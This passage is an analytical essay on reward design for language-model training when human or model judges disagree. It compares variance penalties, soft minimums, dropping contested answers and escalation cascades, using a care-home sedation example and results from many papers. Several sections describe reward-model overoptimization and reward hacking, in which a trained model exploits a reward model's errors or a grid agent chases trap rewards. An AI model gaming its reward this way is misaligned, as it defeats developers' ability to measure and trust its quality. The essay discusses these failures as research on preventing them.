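A fixed λ therefore penalizes value disagreement no matter how many judges there are. Repeated scoring would reduce the part of the SD that comes from random error, but the part that comes from different moral views would remain and still be penalized.

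A shrinking penalty isn't always right either. The standard error measures uncertainty about the judges' average score, not about the drug's effects. In the terror story, 500 judges could establish that the average score for heavy sedation is close to 6.4 without learning whether sedated patients are afraid. Mean minus standard error would then recommend the heavy dose even though the risk of terror was as uncertain as before.

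### Disagreement between reward models

The penalties came into language-model training to guard against errors in reward models. A language model trained hard against a learned reward tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble of five reward models could prevent it, combining their scores by the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They reasoned that the plain mean offers little protection, because the language model can exploit one faulty reward model's high scores even when the others are accurate.

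The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human opinion so that they would have a known standard of quality. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the small reward models learned from these choices. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the choices to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, using the ensemble's minimum or subtracting a variance penalty led to no overoptimization, while using the plain mean led to some when the labels were noisy. All three methods ended with higher scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original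 model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Penalizing spread made sense in this experiment because the gold model supplied one right answer, so whenever two ensemble members gave different scores, at least one was wrong. All five members learned from the same data, including the same reversed labels, and differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order in which they saw the examples. The spread between their scores therefore mostly reflected error, even though the reversed labels imitated human disagreement.

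Such an ensemble would largely miss a moral dispute. If all five reward models learned from the care-home panel's combined votes, they could score heavy sedation above present care by the same margin, and the penalty would be close to zero.

*RewardUQ* tests how far a designer can trust a reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty. It compares four ways of producing that estimate, including ensembles and a method that switches off random parts of a network. The researchers used each method's bounds on the reward to calculate bounds on the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then checked these against recorded choices. For two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The bounds fell on the wrong side of the observed frequencies by less than 0.01.

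Those figures are encouraging, but the test of the bounds is lenient because very wide bounds would also pass. The researchers therefore also ranked methods by how often they were confidently right minus how often they were confidently wrong. No method ranked first in every setting. The model's size and whether it had learned to predict preferences before the experiment mattered more than the method. Smaller models were slightly overconfident when they made confident predictions.

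Calibration here means matching how often people choose each answer. If 80% of people prefer heavy sedation to present care, a well-calibrated model with plenty of data should put the probability at 0.8, with narrow bounds. A reward based on the lower bound would then subtract only a small penalty, as mean minus standard error does with 500 judges. By design, *RewardUQ* covers only uncertainty from limited data. It does not test the estimates during reinforcement learning, when a model may produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

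### Disagreement between annotators

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting (UARD) extends the penalty from reward models to the people who supply the ratings. It also divides by the spread instead of subtracting it:

J = μ / (1 + λ(α × σ_m + β × σ_h))

Here μ is the average of several estimates of an action's value, σ_m is the SD between those estimates, and σ_h is the SD between annotators' ratings. The weights α and β set how much each kind of spread counts. With the standard settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, and no spread between the model's estimates, care plan A would score 5, and plans B and C would each score about 1.5.

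Division keeps positive rewards positive, but it makes the result depend on where the scale starts. If the panel had scored the same plans from −5 to 5, every score would be five points lower. Plan A's reward would be 0, plan B's 0.33 and plan C's 0.06, and heavy sedation would win. When the mean is negative, disagreement raises the reward. For example, a plan with a mean of −4 gets −4 if the judges agree and −1 if their SD is 3. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proves that greater spread lowers the reward, but the proof applies only to positive means.

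The design rests on the explicit assumption that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some quantity that rises with both kinds of spread. The terror story fits this assumption well. Plan B's true score is either 8 or 0, so the average of 6.4 is wrong either way, and the panel's split is a fair warning of that. In the lucidity story, there may be no single true score against which to measure the average's error. The assumption also implies that close agreement means a small error, which is false if every judge has overlooked the same fact.

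UARD's experiments could not test whether human disagreement signals a wrong reward. In the main experiments, an agent moved around a grid containing a real goal and one or more traps, which offered a tempting reward but were bad by the true standard. Three synthetic annotators each reported the true reward plus random noise. The program made one annotator's noise much larger in the traps (an SD of 1.0) than elsewhere (0.2), so the annotators disagreed more there by design.

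Under those conditions the method worked as intended. On the largest grid, UARD cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learning algorithm. On the smallest grid, discounting by the annotators' spread alone reduced trap visits from about 16 to 9, discounting by the spread between value estimates alone reduced them to 4, and using both brought them close to zero. The agent's average true return on that grid was −4.0, which was better than ordinary Q-learning's −19.8 but still well below the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. According to the paper, real annotators have biases, tire and change their minds, and only a test with people could show whether their disagreement is a useful warning.

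### Differences between users

Other designs do not treat disagreement as a sign of error. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that an average cannot distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. They replace the average with a "convex risk measure", one of a family of formulas from mathematical finance that includes the soft minimum. Under any such measure, an option that does at least as well as another in every case cannot count as riskier. Mean minus SD fails this condition, as the fifth judge's 10 for plan C showed. A designer can apply the measure across groups of annotators, although the paper's main analysis applies it across the answers that a model's own answer competes with.

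*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas when a system chooses between finished answers, so the model needs no retraining. The paper treats satisfaction with an answer as varying between users and gives two justifications for penalizing that variation.

The first is a confidence bound. Suppose n people rate each of K answers on a scale from a to b. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer's true average satisfies

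true mean ≥ mean − c × SD × √(log(K/δ)/n) − c × (b − a) × log(K/δ)/n

where c is a constant. The last term is the same for every answer and cannot change the choice. What remains is mean minus λ × SD, with a λ that shrinks as 1/√n.

This bound is very cautious. For three plans, five judges, a ten-point scale and 95% confidence, the last term in a standard version of the inequality with explicit constants is about 28 points, nearly three times the length of the scale. With 500 judges in the same proportions, the bounds would be 4.8 for A, 5.7 for B and 4.6 for C. Zou and colleagues do not claim that their constants are tight. They use the bound to justify the shape of the penalty and choose its size by testing on separate data, so the penalty does not automatically shrink when more people give ratings.

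Their other justification comes from robust optimization, which looks for choices that hold up under unfavourable assumptions. A hypothetical opponent can make a plan look bad by changing how much weight each judge gets, but incurs a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If the penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the worst result the opponent can achieve is exactly the soft minimum. For plan B at β = 0.5, the opponent would put 93% of the weight on the fifth judge. For plan C, which she scored higher than any other judge did, she would get about 1%. The judges who score a plan lowest get the most weight for that plan, which matters for people whose moral views differ from the majority's.

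Mean minus λ × SD can be read in a similar way, but with a different measure of distance and a fixed limit on how far the weights can move. At λ = 1, the worst weighting for plan B gives the fifth judge 60%. But to reach plan C's score of 2.8, the opponent would have to give her a weight of −20%. Without negative weights, plan C can't score below 4, so the formula puts it 1.2 points below its true worst case. Zou and colleagues note that the formula can do this, and use the soft minimum as their main rule.

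They explain the shrinking SD penalty as a way to account for having few ratings, and the soft minimum as risk aversion that more ratings would not remove. They add that high variance in ratings often reflects real differences between people.

People rated the chosen answers on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. Every rule chose from the same pool of answers, and the raters who evaluated the choices were not the ones whose scores guided them. The best-performing version, DARC-ε, picks the answer with the smallest spread among those whose soft minimum is close to the highest. Its answers had an average rating of 8.08 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for choosing the answer with the highest estimated mean. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the average rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the SD between raters fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a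 comparison of the same two rules in the appendix found increases of only 0.13 points overall and 0.35 on contested prompts.

The penalty for disagreement must have raised the average rating by offsetting errors in the estimates, because if the system had known every answer's true average rating, no rule could have done better than picking the highest. When few people have rated an answer, widely scattered ratings can easily make it look better than it is, and the penalty makes the system less likely to pick such an answer. The human results therefore support penalizing spread to protect against estimation noise, but they don't support lowering an answer's reward because people dispute it on moral grounds.

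The disputes were also mild, with an SD of 1.00 on the contested prompts, less than a third of plan B's 3.2. Zou and colleagues report a large improvement in the worst tenth of cases, from 6.73 to 7.62, but those cases are prompts whose ratings the researchers had already averaged across people, so the figure does not measure how the least satisfied rater fared.

When human ratings are unavailable, DARC estimates the spread by rewording an answer several times and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. This change is only an indirect measure of how much people would disagree.

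### Uneven scores across criteria

The same formulas can combine scores for different qualities of one answer. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) use a language-model judge to mark each answer against 5 to 17 criteria during training. Averaging the marks can let an answer make up for a serious omission by doing well on everything else. Their method standardizes the marks on each criterion across the answers to one prompt, then combines each answer's marks with a soft minimum, so improving an answer's weakest criterion raises its reward the most. During medical training, they gradually raised the harshness setting (k, which plays the same role as β) from 0.5 to 2.

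The researchers tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring criteria that its developers checked against doctors' preferences. They ran each method five times and compared the best checkpoint from each run. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored an average of 0.254 with RVPO and 0.207 with GDPO, a method that averages the standardized marks. The gap was much wider at the end of training (0.217 to 0.042) because the GDPO models had deteriorated.

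The soft minimum's advantage over other methods was smaller. At the same model size, a hard minimum reached 0.243 at its best checkpoint, and a judge that gave each answer a single overall score reached 0.242. For the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the variance directly did about as well as the soft minimum.

Nearly everyone wants medical advice to be accurate and complete, so a large spread across criteria like these usually means the answer has a weakness. The spread would mean something else if the criteria came from people with opposing moral views. Suppose the training program treated each care-home judge as a criterion. With k = 1, RVPO's formula would give −0.33 for plan A, 0.12 for B and −0.78 for C, so B, heavy sedation, would score highest. With k = 2, the scores would be −0.33, −0.43 and −0.87, and A, present care, would score highest. Increasing k during training, which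 the researchers do to make learning more stable, would in this case change which treatment the model learns to recommend.

A rule that gives more weight to low marks may also give more weight to judging errors. To test this, Montero and colleagues reversed the judge's marks on one criterion at random half the time, which left no information in them. The hard minimum then gave this criterion 2.10 times the weight it would have had if all criteria counted equally, up from 0.92 times before the change. The soft minimum gave it 1.19 times equal weight, up from 1.01. Neither rule lowered the criterion's weight when its marks became unreliable, but the soft minimum raised it much less.

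The corruption had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores. However, the test used only the smallest medical model (3 billion parameters), and its errors were independent across answers, so the model had no pattern to exploit. If a judge consistently marked down answers with a particular feature, the model could learn to avoid that feature.

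## Rewards that abstain when judges disagree

Under abstention, a plan gets no reward of its own when judges disagree about it, whereas a disagreement penalty still gives every plan a reward, however low. Developers can abstain during training by leaving contested answers out of an update, or before training by removing contested examples from the data. They can also pass a contested case to a stronger judge or a person.

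### Dropping contested answers from an update

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built abstention into GRPO. Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), has two language models rate each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. It then handles each group of answers as follows:

1. For each answer, compute the range statistic d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1), where ratings run from 1 to L. Full agreement gives 0, and ratings at opposite ends of the scale give 1.
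2. Mark the answer as contested if d is above a threshold τ. On a five-point scale, τ = 0.30 allows a gap of up to 1.2 points.
3. Average the rewards of the uncontested answers in the group.
4. Give every contested answer that average as its reward.

A contested answer now receives a reward equal to the group's average, so its GRPO advantage is zero and it has no direct effect on the update.

On the care-home panel's scale, d is 0 for plan A (present care), 0.8 for plan B (heavy sedation) and 0.6 for plan C (no sedation). With τ = 0.30, RaRE would drop B and C. All three plans would then have a reward of 5, so the model would learn nothing from the group. A disagreement penalty would have taught it to propose plan A.

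Suppose the model also writes a plan D, which keeps the light dose and adds a companion at night, and every judge gives it a 7. B and C each get the average of A and D, which is 6. The advantages are +1.41 for D, −1.41 for A and zero for the other two. The model learns to avoid present care, which no judge scored below 5, and gets no feedback on heavy sedation, which one judge scored 0. If the model was already proposing A more often than D, a small update can even make heavy sedation slightly more likely, because A loses more probability than D gains and the probabilities of all plans must add up to 1.

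Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench. They used two pairs of judges. Some versions of the reward gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one rating.

| Reward during training | DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Better judge of the pair, alone | 0.338 | 0.339 |
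| Plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Plain average with dropping | 0.347 | 0.295 |
| Confidence-weighted average | – | 0.330 |
| Confidence-weighted average with dropping | – | 0.364 |

With the first pair, dropping about 5% of answers raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347, above the best of the five single judges tested (0.339). The best version of RaRE reached 0.364. But dropping answers did not help every reward. With the second pair and a plain average, the score was 0.295, well below either judge's score alone.

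The results also depended heavily on the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the first pair scored 0.314 without dropping any answers and 0.330 with τ = 0.30, but between 0.251 and 0.301 with the three other thresholds. One of those, τ = 0.35, dropped only 2% of answers and scored 0.273. Dropping so few answers seems unlikely to lower the score that much, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The paper's confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the questions, so they do not cover such differences.

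GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the researchers had a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade them again. The best version of RaRE still came first, with 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. The plain average with dropping fell to 0.322, below DeepSeek-V3.1.

Some of the dropped answers show why the judges disagreed. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say the refusal should stand, but the model's answer said the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and a newer DeepSeek model 1.96. The rubric had already settled the moral question, and the judges differed in how strictly they applied it. Dropping the answer meant the model got no correction for contradicting the rubric.

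RaRE dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 answers in four such runs, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases. The judges seem to differ mostly in leniency. If one judge always rated answers 1.3 points higher than the other, RaRE would drop every answer even though both judges ranked them identically. Calibrating the judges would preserve information that RaRE discards.

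Medical rubrics list what the better answers contain, so the HealthBench gains suggest that dropping cases where judges disagree can remove unreliable scores. The gains are weak evidence about moral disputes, in which both scores may be reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that even on medical questions, the filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly notices a danger that the other misses. The fifth judge in the terror story notices such a danger, and dropping plan B would discard her warning.

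### Removing contested examples from the data

Abstention can also happen before training, as when Hendrycks and colleagues discarded disputed rankings from the ETHICS dataset. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output.

Such filtering makes sense if the disputed labels are mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which recorded preferences to keep and which to reverse. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept preferences and 92% of the reversed ones, so most of the labels that the filter overturned were wrong. But Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to items with high variance, whether within one annotator's ratings or between annotators. Variance between annotators can come from people who consistently hold opposing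 views.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared removal with other ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. They built five training sets from the 5,475 toxicity ratings and trained seven small "uncensored" models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each set by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

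| Training set | Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Keeps every rating | 0.242 |
| Average | Rounds the mean rating to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | Keeps the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 0.158 |
| Random selection | Keeps one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Keeps only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

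Requiring full consensus gave by far the worst result, but it also left much less training data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 could have remained. The paper does not report the size of each training set. The experiment also had no random sample of the same size as the consensus set, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall came from removing disputed answers and how much from having fewer examples.

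The gap between averaging and majority vote is more informative, because both keep one label per answer. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, which may be why majority vote did little better than one person's rating. Averaging hides disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3, but it uses every rating and did nearly as well as keeping them all separate. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but their results better support a simpler claim, that a developer should use every rater's opinion.

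*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots designed to be engaging, supports the same conclusion. Its reward models learned well from data that kept conflicting labels, even when tested only on examples where three annotators agreed. The paper cautions that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Neither experiment tested whether the resulting model handled moral disputes well, and a model can become less toxic or more engaging while always taking the same side in them.

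### The default that nobody scores

When a developer takes no side on a contested matter by withholding the reward, the model still has to answer questions about it, and it will tend to answer as it did before. Suppose the care-home model proposed heavy sedation in 70% of its drafts before training. If RaRE drops plans B and C every time they appear, the model may still propose heavy sedation in about 70% of drafts afterwards. That rate came from the text the model first learned from and whatever training followed, not from the panel's scores for heavy sedation, and nobody asked the judges whether it was acceptable.

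In Ali and colleagues' experiment, for example, the consensus-trained models began without the usual safety restrictions, and training on agreed answers left most of their toxicity in place. The cause may have been the filter or the small amount of data.

Abstention has a different default when the system only selects among finished answers. If it rules out plans B and C, it returns plan A, so the resident's present care continues. If every plan is contested, it needs a fallback chosen in advance, such as returning a standard reply or asking the staff. The same threshold can thus lead to present care when the system selects among answers and to mostly heavy sedation after training.

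The default can also shift during training without anyone scoring it, because training on one quality can alter another. When Ali and colleagues trained models only on toxicity ratings, the models' emotional-awareness scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.083 for models trained on emotional-awareness ratings. That change was welcome, but training on uncontested care plans could likewise change how often a model recommends sedation in contested ones.

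Withholding a reward can be safer than giving a wrong one. In the terror story, reinforcing heavy sedation before anyone has checked the evidence could do serious harm, so there is good reason to wait. But the safety of waiting depends on what the model does in the meantime. The developer can check this by sampling the model's usual answers to contested questions before and after training and having the judges score them against the alternatives, including a handover to staff. The scores may still conflict, but the developer will at least know which behaviour the abstention is preserving.

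### Passing contested cases to another judge

Escalation sends the matter to someone or something better placed to decide, instead of leaving it to the default. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a cascade of language-model judges with a statistical guarantee. A cheap model first compares two answers. To estimate its confidence, the system queries it several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averages the probabilities it gives. If the average for its preferred answer is high enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise a stronger model tries, and if the strongest is also unsure, the system abstains.

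The thresholds come from a calibration set of comparisons that people have already labelled. For each model, the researchers start with a very strict threshold and lower it for as long as an upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit α. The result is

P(judge's choice = human choice | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers aimed for 85% agreement with δ = 0.1. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and left the rest undecided.

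The guarantee requires each comparison to have one human choice that counts as correct. When several people labelled a comparison, Jung and colleagues use the most common label. Four of the five care-home judges prefer heavy sedation to present care, so a cascade that always picked heavy sedation would agree perfectly with "humans", even though the fifth judge thinks the choice is terrible. With only one label per comparison, as in the Chatbot Arena calibration data, no verdict on such a question could match a randomly chosen judge more than 80% of the time. A target of 85% would then make the cascade more likely to abstain. Whether it abstains on the lucidity dispute can therefore depend on how many people labelled each example.

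The cascade tends to abstain on comparisons where human annotators disagree more. An average of 81.5% of annotators shared the majority's preference on comparisons it declined to judge, against 90.2% on those it judged. But it has no information about why they disagreed. Its guarantee also holds only on average, over comparisons like those in the calibration set. If sedation cases are rare, the cascade could get all of them wrong and still meet its target.

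Later methods still assume a single right answer. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the share of accepted verdicts that differ from the true label. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from two answers to as many as 20. With so many options, a judge's probabilities are spread across many answers and no longer reliably indicate whether people would agree. The system first makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α, then picks one answer or abstains. If α and the permitted error in the second step are both 10%, agreement on accepted cases should be at least 81%, provided that greater confidence does not make the shortlist less reliable. The proof also assumes that every question has exactly one answer that humans like best. In the lucidity story, that is true only after someone has chosen a rule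 for combining the judges' views.

The assumption is much easier to defend for facts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge check answers to factual questions. When the judge is unsure, it searches the web and judges again with the new evidence, abstaining only if still unsure. This is close to what the terror story requires. Badshah and colleagues describe the remaining cases as flagged for human review, but they excluded those cases without any such review.

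In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether cited sources were relevant and supported the claims attached to them. The models disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions, and a single model dissented in 44% of those. A human reviewer checked every decision and settled the disputed ones. On the disputed decisions, individual models matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on factual support, so no model could reliably have replaced the reviewer.

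A system that escalates only when judges disagree will miss the mistakes they share, so checking the unanimous decisions too was a sensible precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge model was confidently wrong. When three language-model judges assessed the same cases, 242 of their 252 verdicts repeated the wrong answer.

Leung and colleagues' reviewer could settle disputes by reading the source. Similarly, a doctor who receives the terror story can examine sedated patients. Her medical knowledge won't settle the lucidity story, and unless she has a stated rule for weighing comfort against lucidity, her decision would replace the panel's view with her own.

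## What these rules do to minority moral positions

Critics of standard annotation practice say it favours whatever most people already believe. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and argues that statistical models often mistake plural values for error. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) calls the danger "perspectival homogenization", which happens when part of a system's design excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. A majority vote can exclude the minority's judgment entirely, while an average may only weaken it.

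A disagreement penalty, by contrast, gives extra weight to a minority's disapproval of an option, but it can make a minority's approval count against an option. The penalty therefore helps a minority block options it thinks are bad but makes it harder for the same minority to get what it values. This assumes, as in the lucidity story, that the judges agree on the facts, use the scale the same way and differ only in their moral views.

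### How much a minority's scores count

Suppose every judge gives an option the same score, and then a share p of them raise their scores by d points. The mean rises by pd. The SD, which was zero, rises to d√(p(1−p)). If the reward is mean minus λ × SD, it changes by

d(p − λ√(p(1−p)))

If the same judges lower their scores by d points instead, the mean falls by pd and the SD rises just as much as before, so the reward changes by

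−d(p + λ√(p(1−p)))

Under a plain average, gains and losses would both count at p. With λ = 1, they count as follows.

| Share of judges who move | Change in reward per point gained | Change in reward per point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 5% | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 20% | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 |
| 80% | +0.40 | −1.20 |

One judge in five therefore has three times her share of influence when she thinks an option is worse than the others do, and negative influence when she thinks it is better. Relative to the minority's size, both effects are stronger for smaller minorities. A loss seen by 1% of judges counts for about 11 times their share, and a gain for about −9 times.

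A gain lowers the reward whenever p is less than λ√(p(1−p)). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p < λ²(1−p), or

p < λ²/(1 + λ²)

At λ = 1, the threshold is one half, so any improvement that only a minority of judges see lowers the reward. The threshold is 20% at λ = 0.5 and 80% at λ = 2, where even a gain that three-quarters of the panel see would lower the reward. Choosing a small λ doesn't avoid the problem on a large panel. With 101 judges, a gain that only one sees lowers the reward at any λ above 0.1.

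The judges can start from unequal scores. If one of n judges raises her score slightly, the reward changes by (1 − λz)/n for each point, where z is the number of SDs by which her score exceeds the mean. At λ = 1, any judge whose score is more than one SD above the mean lowers the reward by raising her score. In the care home, the fifth judge's score is two SDs below the mean for plan B (heavy sedation) and two SDs above it for plan C (no sedation), so her weights are 60% for plan B and −20% for plan C, as in the table.

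### Options that nobody thinks are worse

Suppose the care-home model drafts a plan E, which keeps the light dose but skips it on afternoons when the resident's daughter visits. Four judges think this makes no difference and give it a 5, the same score they gave plan A (present care). The fifth judge, who values lucidity, gives it a 10. The mean is 6 and the SD is 2, so at λ = 1 plan E gets a reward of 4, while plan A gets 5. The system therefore keeps the resident sedated during the visits, although no judge thinks this is better than plan E and one thinks it is much worse.

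The same thing can happen when every judge prefers the new plan. If the other four judges raised their scores for plan E to 5.8, its reward would be 4.96, still below plan A's. Mean minus SD therefore violates what economists call the Pareto principle, which requires that an option everyone prefers rank higher.

Financial economists have long had a similar problem with investors who judge a portfolio by its mean and variance. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) gives an example in which such an investor prefers the market with lower payoffs, because an extra 0.9 in the best outcome adds too much variance. The paper lets the investor set aside part of the winnings before calculating the mean and variance. If a designer did the same with mean minus SD, she could ignore the fifth judge's extra five points for plan E and give E a reward of 5, equal to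 plan A's. The judge's approval would no longer lower E's reward, but it wouldn't raise it either.

The other penalties differ in how they treat a single judge's gain. The next table shows how the reward changes when five judges all start at a score of 5 and one moves to 10 or to 0, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Rule | One judge moves from 5 to 10 | One judge moves from 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | +1 | −1 |
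| Mean minus SD | −1 | −3 |
| Mean minus variance | −3 | −5 |
| Minimum | 0 | −5 |
| Soft minimum | +0.4 | −2.3 |

When the reward is the mean score minus the variance, one of five judges can raise it by adding up to 1.25 points to her score for an option. A larger increase lowers the reward, so her strong approval hurts the option.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a family of rules that runs from the lowest score through the average to the highest. Under all of them, the reward never falls when a score rises. The minimum and the soft minimum belong to this family, but neither gives a minority's gains much weight. Under the minimum, those gains don't change the reward unless the minority had the lowest scores to begin with. Under the soft minimum, a gain seen by a share p of judges can add at most −(1/β) × log(1 − p), however high their scores, which is 0.45 points for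 one judge in five.

### The fifth judge and the three care plans

The fifth judge is better off with a penalty than with a plain average. The average selects heavy sedation, which she scored 0, and all four penalties select present care, which she scored 5.

She would do even better with plan C, which she scored 10. Each of the other judges scored plan C one point below present care, while she scored it five points above. The plain average ranks plan C above present care, 5.2 to 5, but all four penalties rank it below. The majority also loses its first choice, because it gets present care, which it scored 5, instead of heavy sedation, which it scored 8. The penalty therefore favours present care, which no judge scored highest, over the plan each side preferred.

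Mean minus SD also gives the fifth judge a reason to misreport her view. If she gave plan C a 4 like everyone else, its reward would rise from 2.8 to 4. If she also gave present care a 0, its reward would fall to 2. Heavy sedation would stay at 3.2, so the system would choose plan C. She would get her favourite plan by hiding her enthusiasm for it and exaggerating her objection to present care, while an honest judge with the same convictions would not get it.

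### Abstention in both directions

A single judge has even more power when the system drops contested answers. In the method of Liu and colleagues, whether an answer is contested depends only on its highest and lowest ratings. On the care-home scale with a threshold of 0.30, the fifth judge can stop the model learning from an answer by scoring it more than three points above or below colleagues who agree with each other. She could do this even if she had four hundred colleagues instead of four. She can stop training from reinforcing heavy sedation, but her 10 for plan C also stops it from reinforcing that plan.

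Liu and colleagues tested only pairs of judges. Larger panels would drop more answers, because they are more likely to include someone with an unusual view. Suppose one person in ten holds a moral view that puts their rating on some question more than three points away from everyone else's. Random pairs of judges would split on that question 18% of the time, and random panels of twenty would split 88% of the time. A developer who recruits a larger panel to hear more views would then train the model less on the questions where those views differ.

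Research on classifiers suggests that abstention can disadvantage some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that, on five image and text datasets, abstaining on uncertain cases could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. For some groups, more abstention even lowered accuracy on the remaining cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. Those classification tasks had correct answers, so the findings don't carry over directly to moral disputes, but they do show that designers should check whose cases the system leaves out.

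### A minority that condemns a common practice

Whether a penalty helps a minority depends on what counts as the default. Suppose a care home is choosing between a meat menu and a vegetarian menu, and one of five judges thinks that eating meat seriously wrongs animals. She gives the meat menu 0 and the vegetarian menu 9. The other four enjoy meat and give the menus 7 and 4. The meat menu wins on the plain average, 5.6 to 5, but subtracting one standard deviation from each average makes the vegetarian menu win, 3 to 2.8, so the minority's objection overturns a common practice.

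Now suppose the home already serves meat and asks the judges to score changes from the present menu. Every judge gives keeping the menu a 0, so the scores have no spread. Four judges give switching to vegetarian food −3, and the fifth gives it +9. If the home already served vegetarian food, four judges would give switching to meat +3, and the fifth would give it −9.

| What the judges score | Reward for meat | Reward for vegetarian food | Winner |
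|---|---|---|---|
| Each menu on its own | 2.8 | 3.0 | Vegetarian |
| Changes from a meat menu | 0 | −5.4 | Meat |
| Changes from a vegetarian menu | −4.2 | 0 | Vegetarian |

The judges' moral views are the same in all three rows. When they score changes to the menu, each home keeps its current one. The penalty strongly protects a minority whose values match existing practice, but when a minority condemns the practice, the penalty protects the practice instead. Designers do sometimes score by comparison. Zou and colleagues, for example, repeated their analysis with each answer scored against a base answer instead of on an absolute scale.

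Even absolute scores may not help the minority if the model never proposes an alternative. If every menu it drafts contains meat, the fifth judge gives each one a 0, and they all receive the same penalty. Training depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so her objection has no effect.

Abstention is worse for this minority. The judges are seven points apart on the meat menu and five points apart on the vegetarian one, so the system drops both. A model that learned to plan meals from ordinary menus will then usually keep proposing meat.

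### The case for a veto

Defenders of the penalty can accept this arithmetic and still argue that losses should count for more than gains. Suppose a plan would raise nineteen judges' scores from 5 to 6 and lower the twentieth's from 5 to 0, because by her standards it does something terrible to the resident. The average rises to 5.7, so a system that averages scores will adopt the plan. Subtracting one SD gives 4.4, which is below the original 5, so a system with the penalty will reject it. Many people think that small benefits to many shouldn't outweigh a grave harm to one person, and the penalty applies that view. Caution also has a practical advantage when harm is irreversible, since the home can try a rejected improvement next year.

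The penalty also works when no one has identified the minority in advance. Zou and colleagues point out that methods that protect named groups need to know which group each person belongs to. A moral minority may not correspond to any age group, religion or nationality in the records, but its low scores will still widen the spread.

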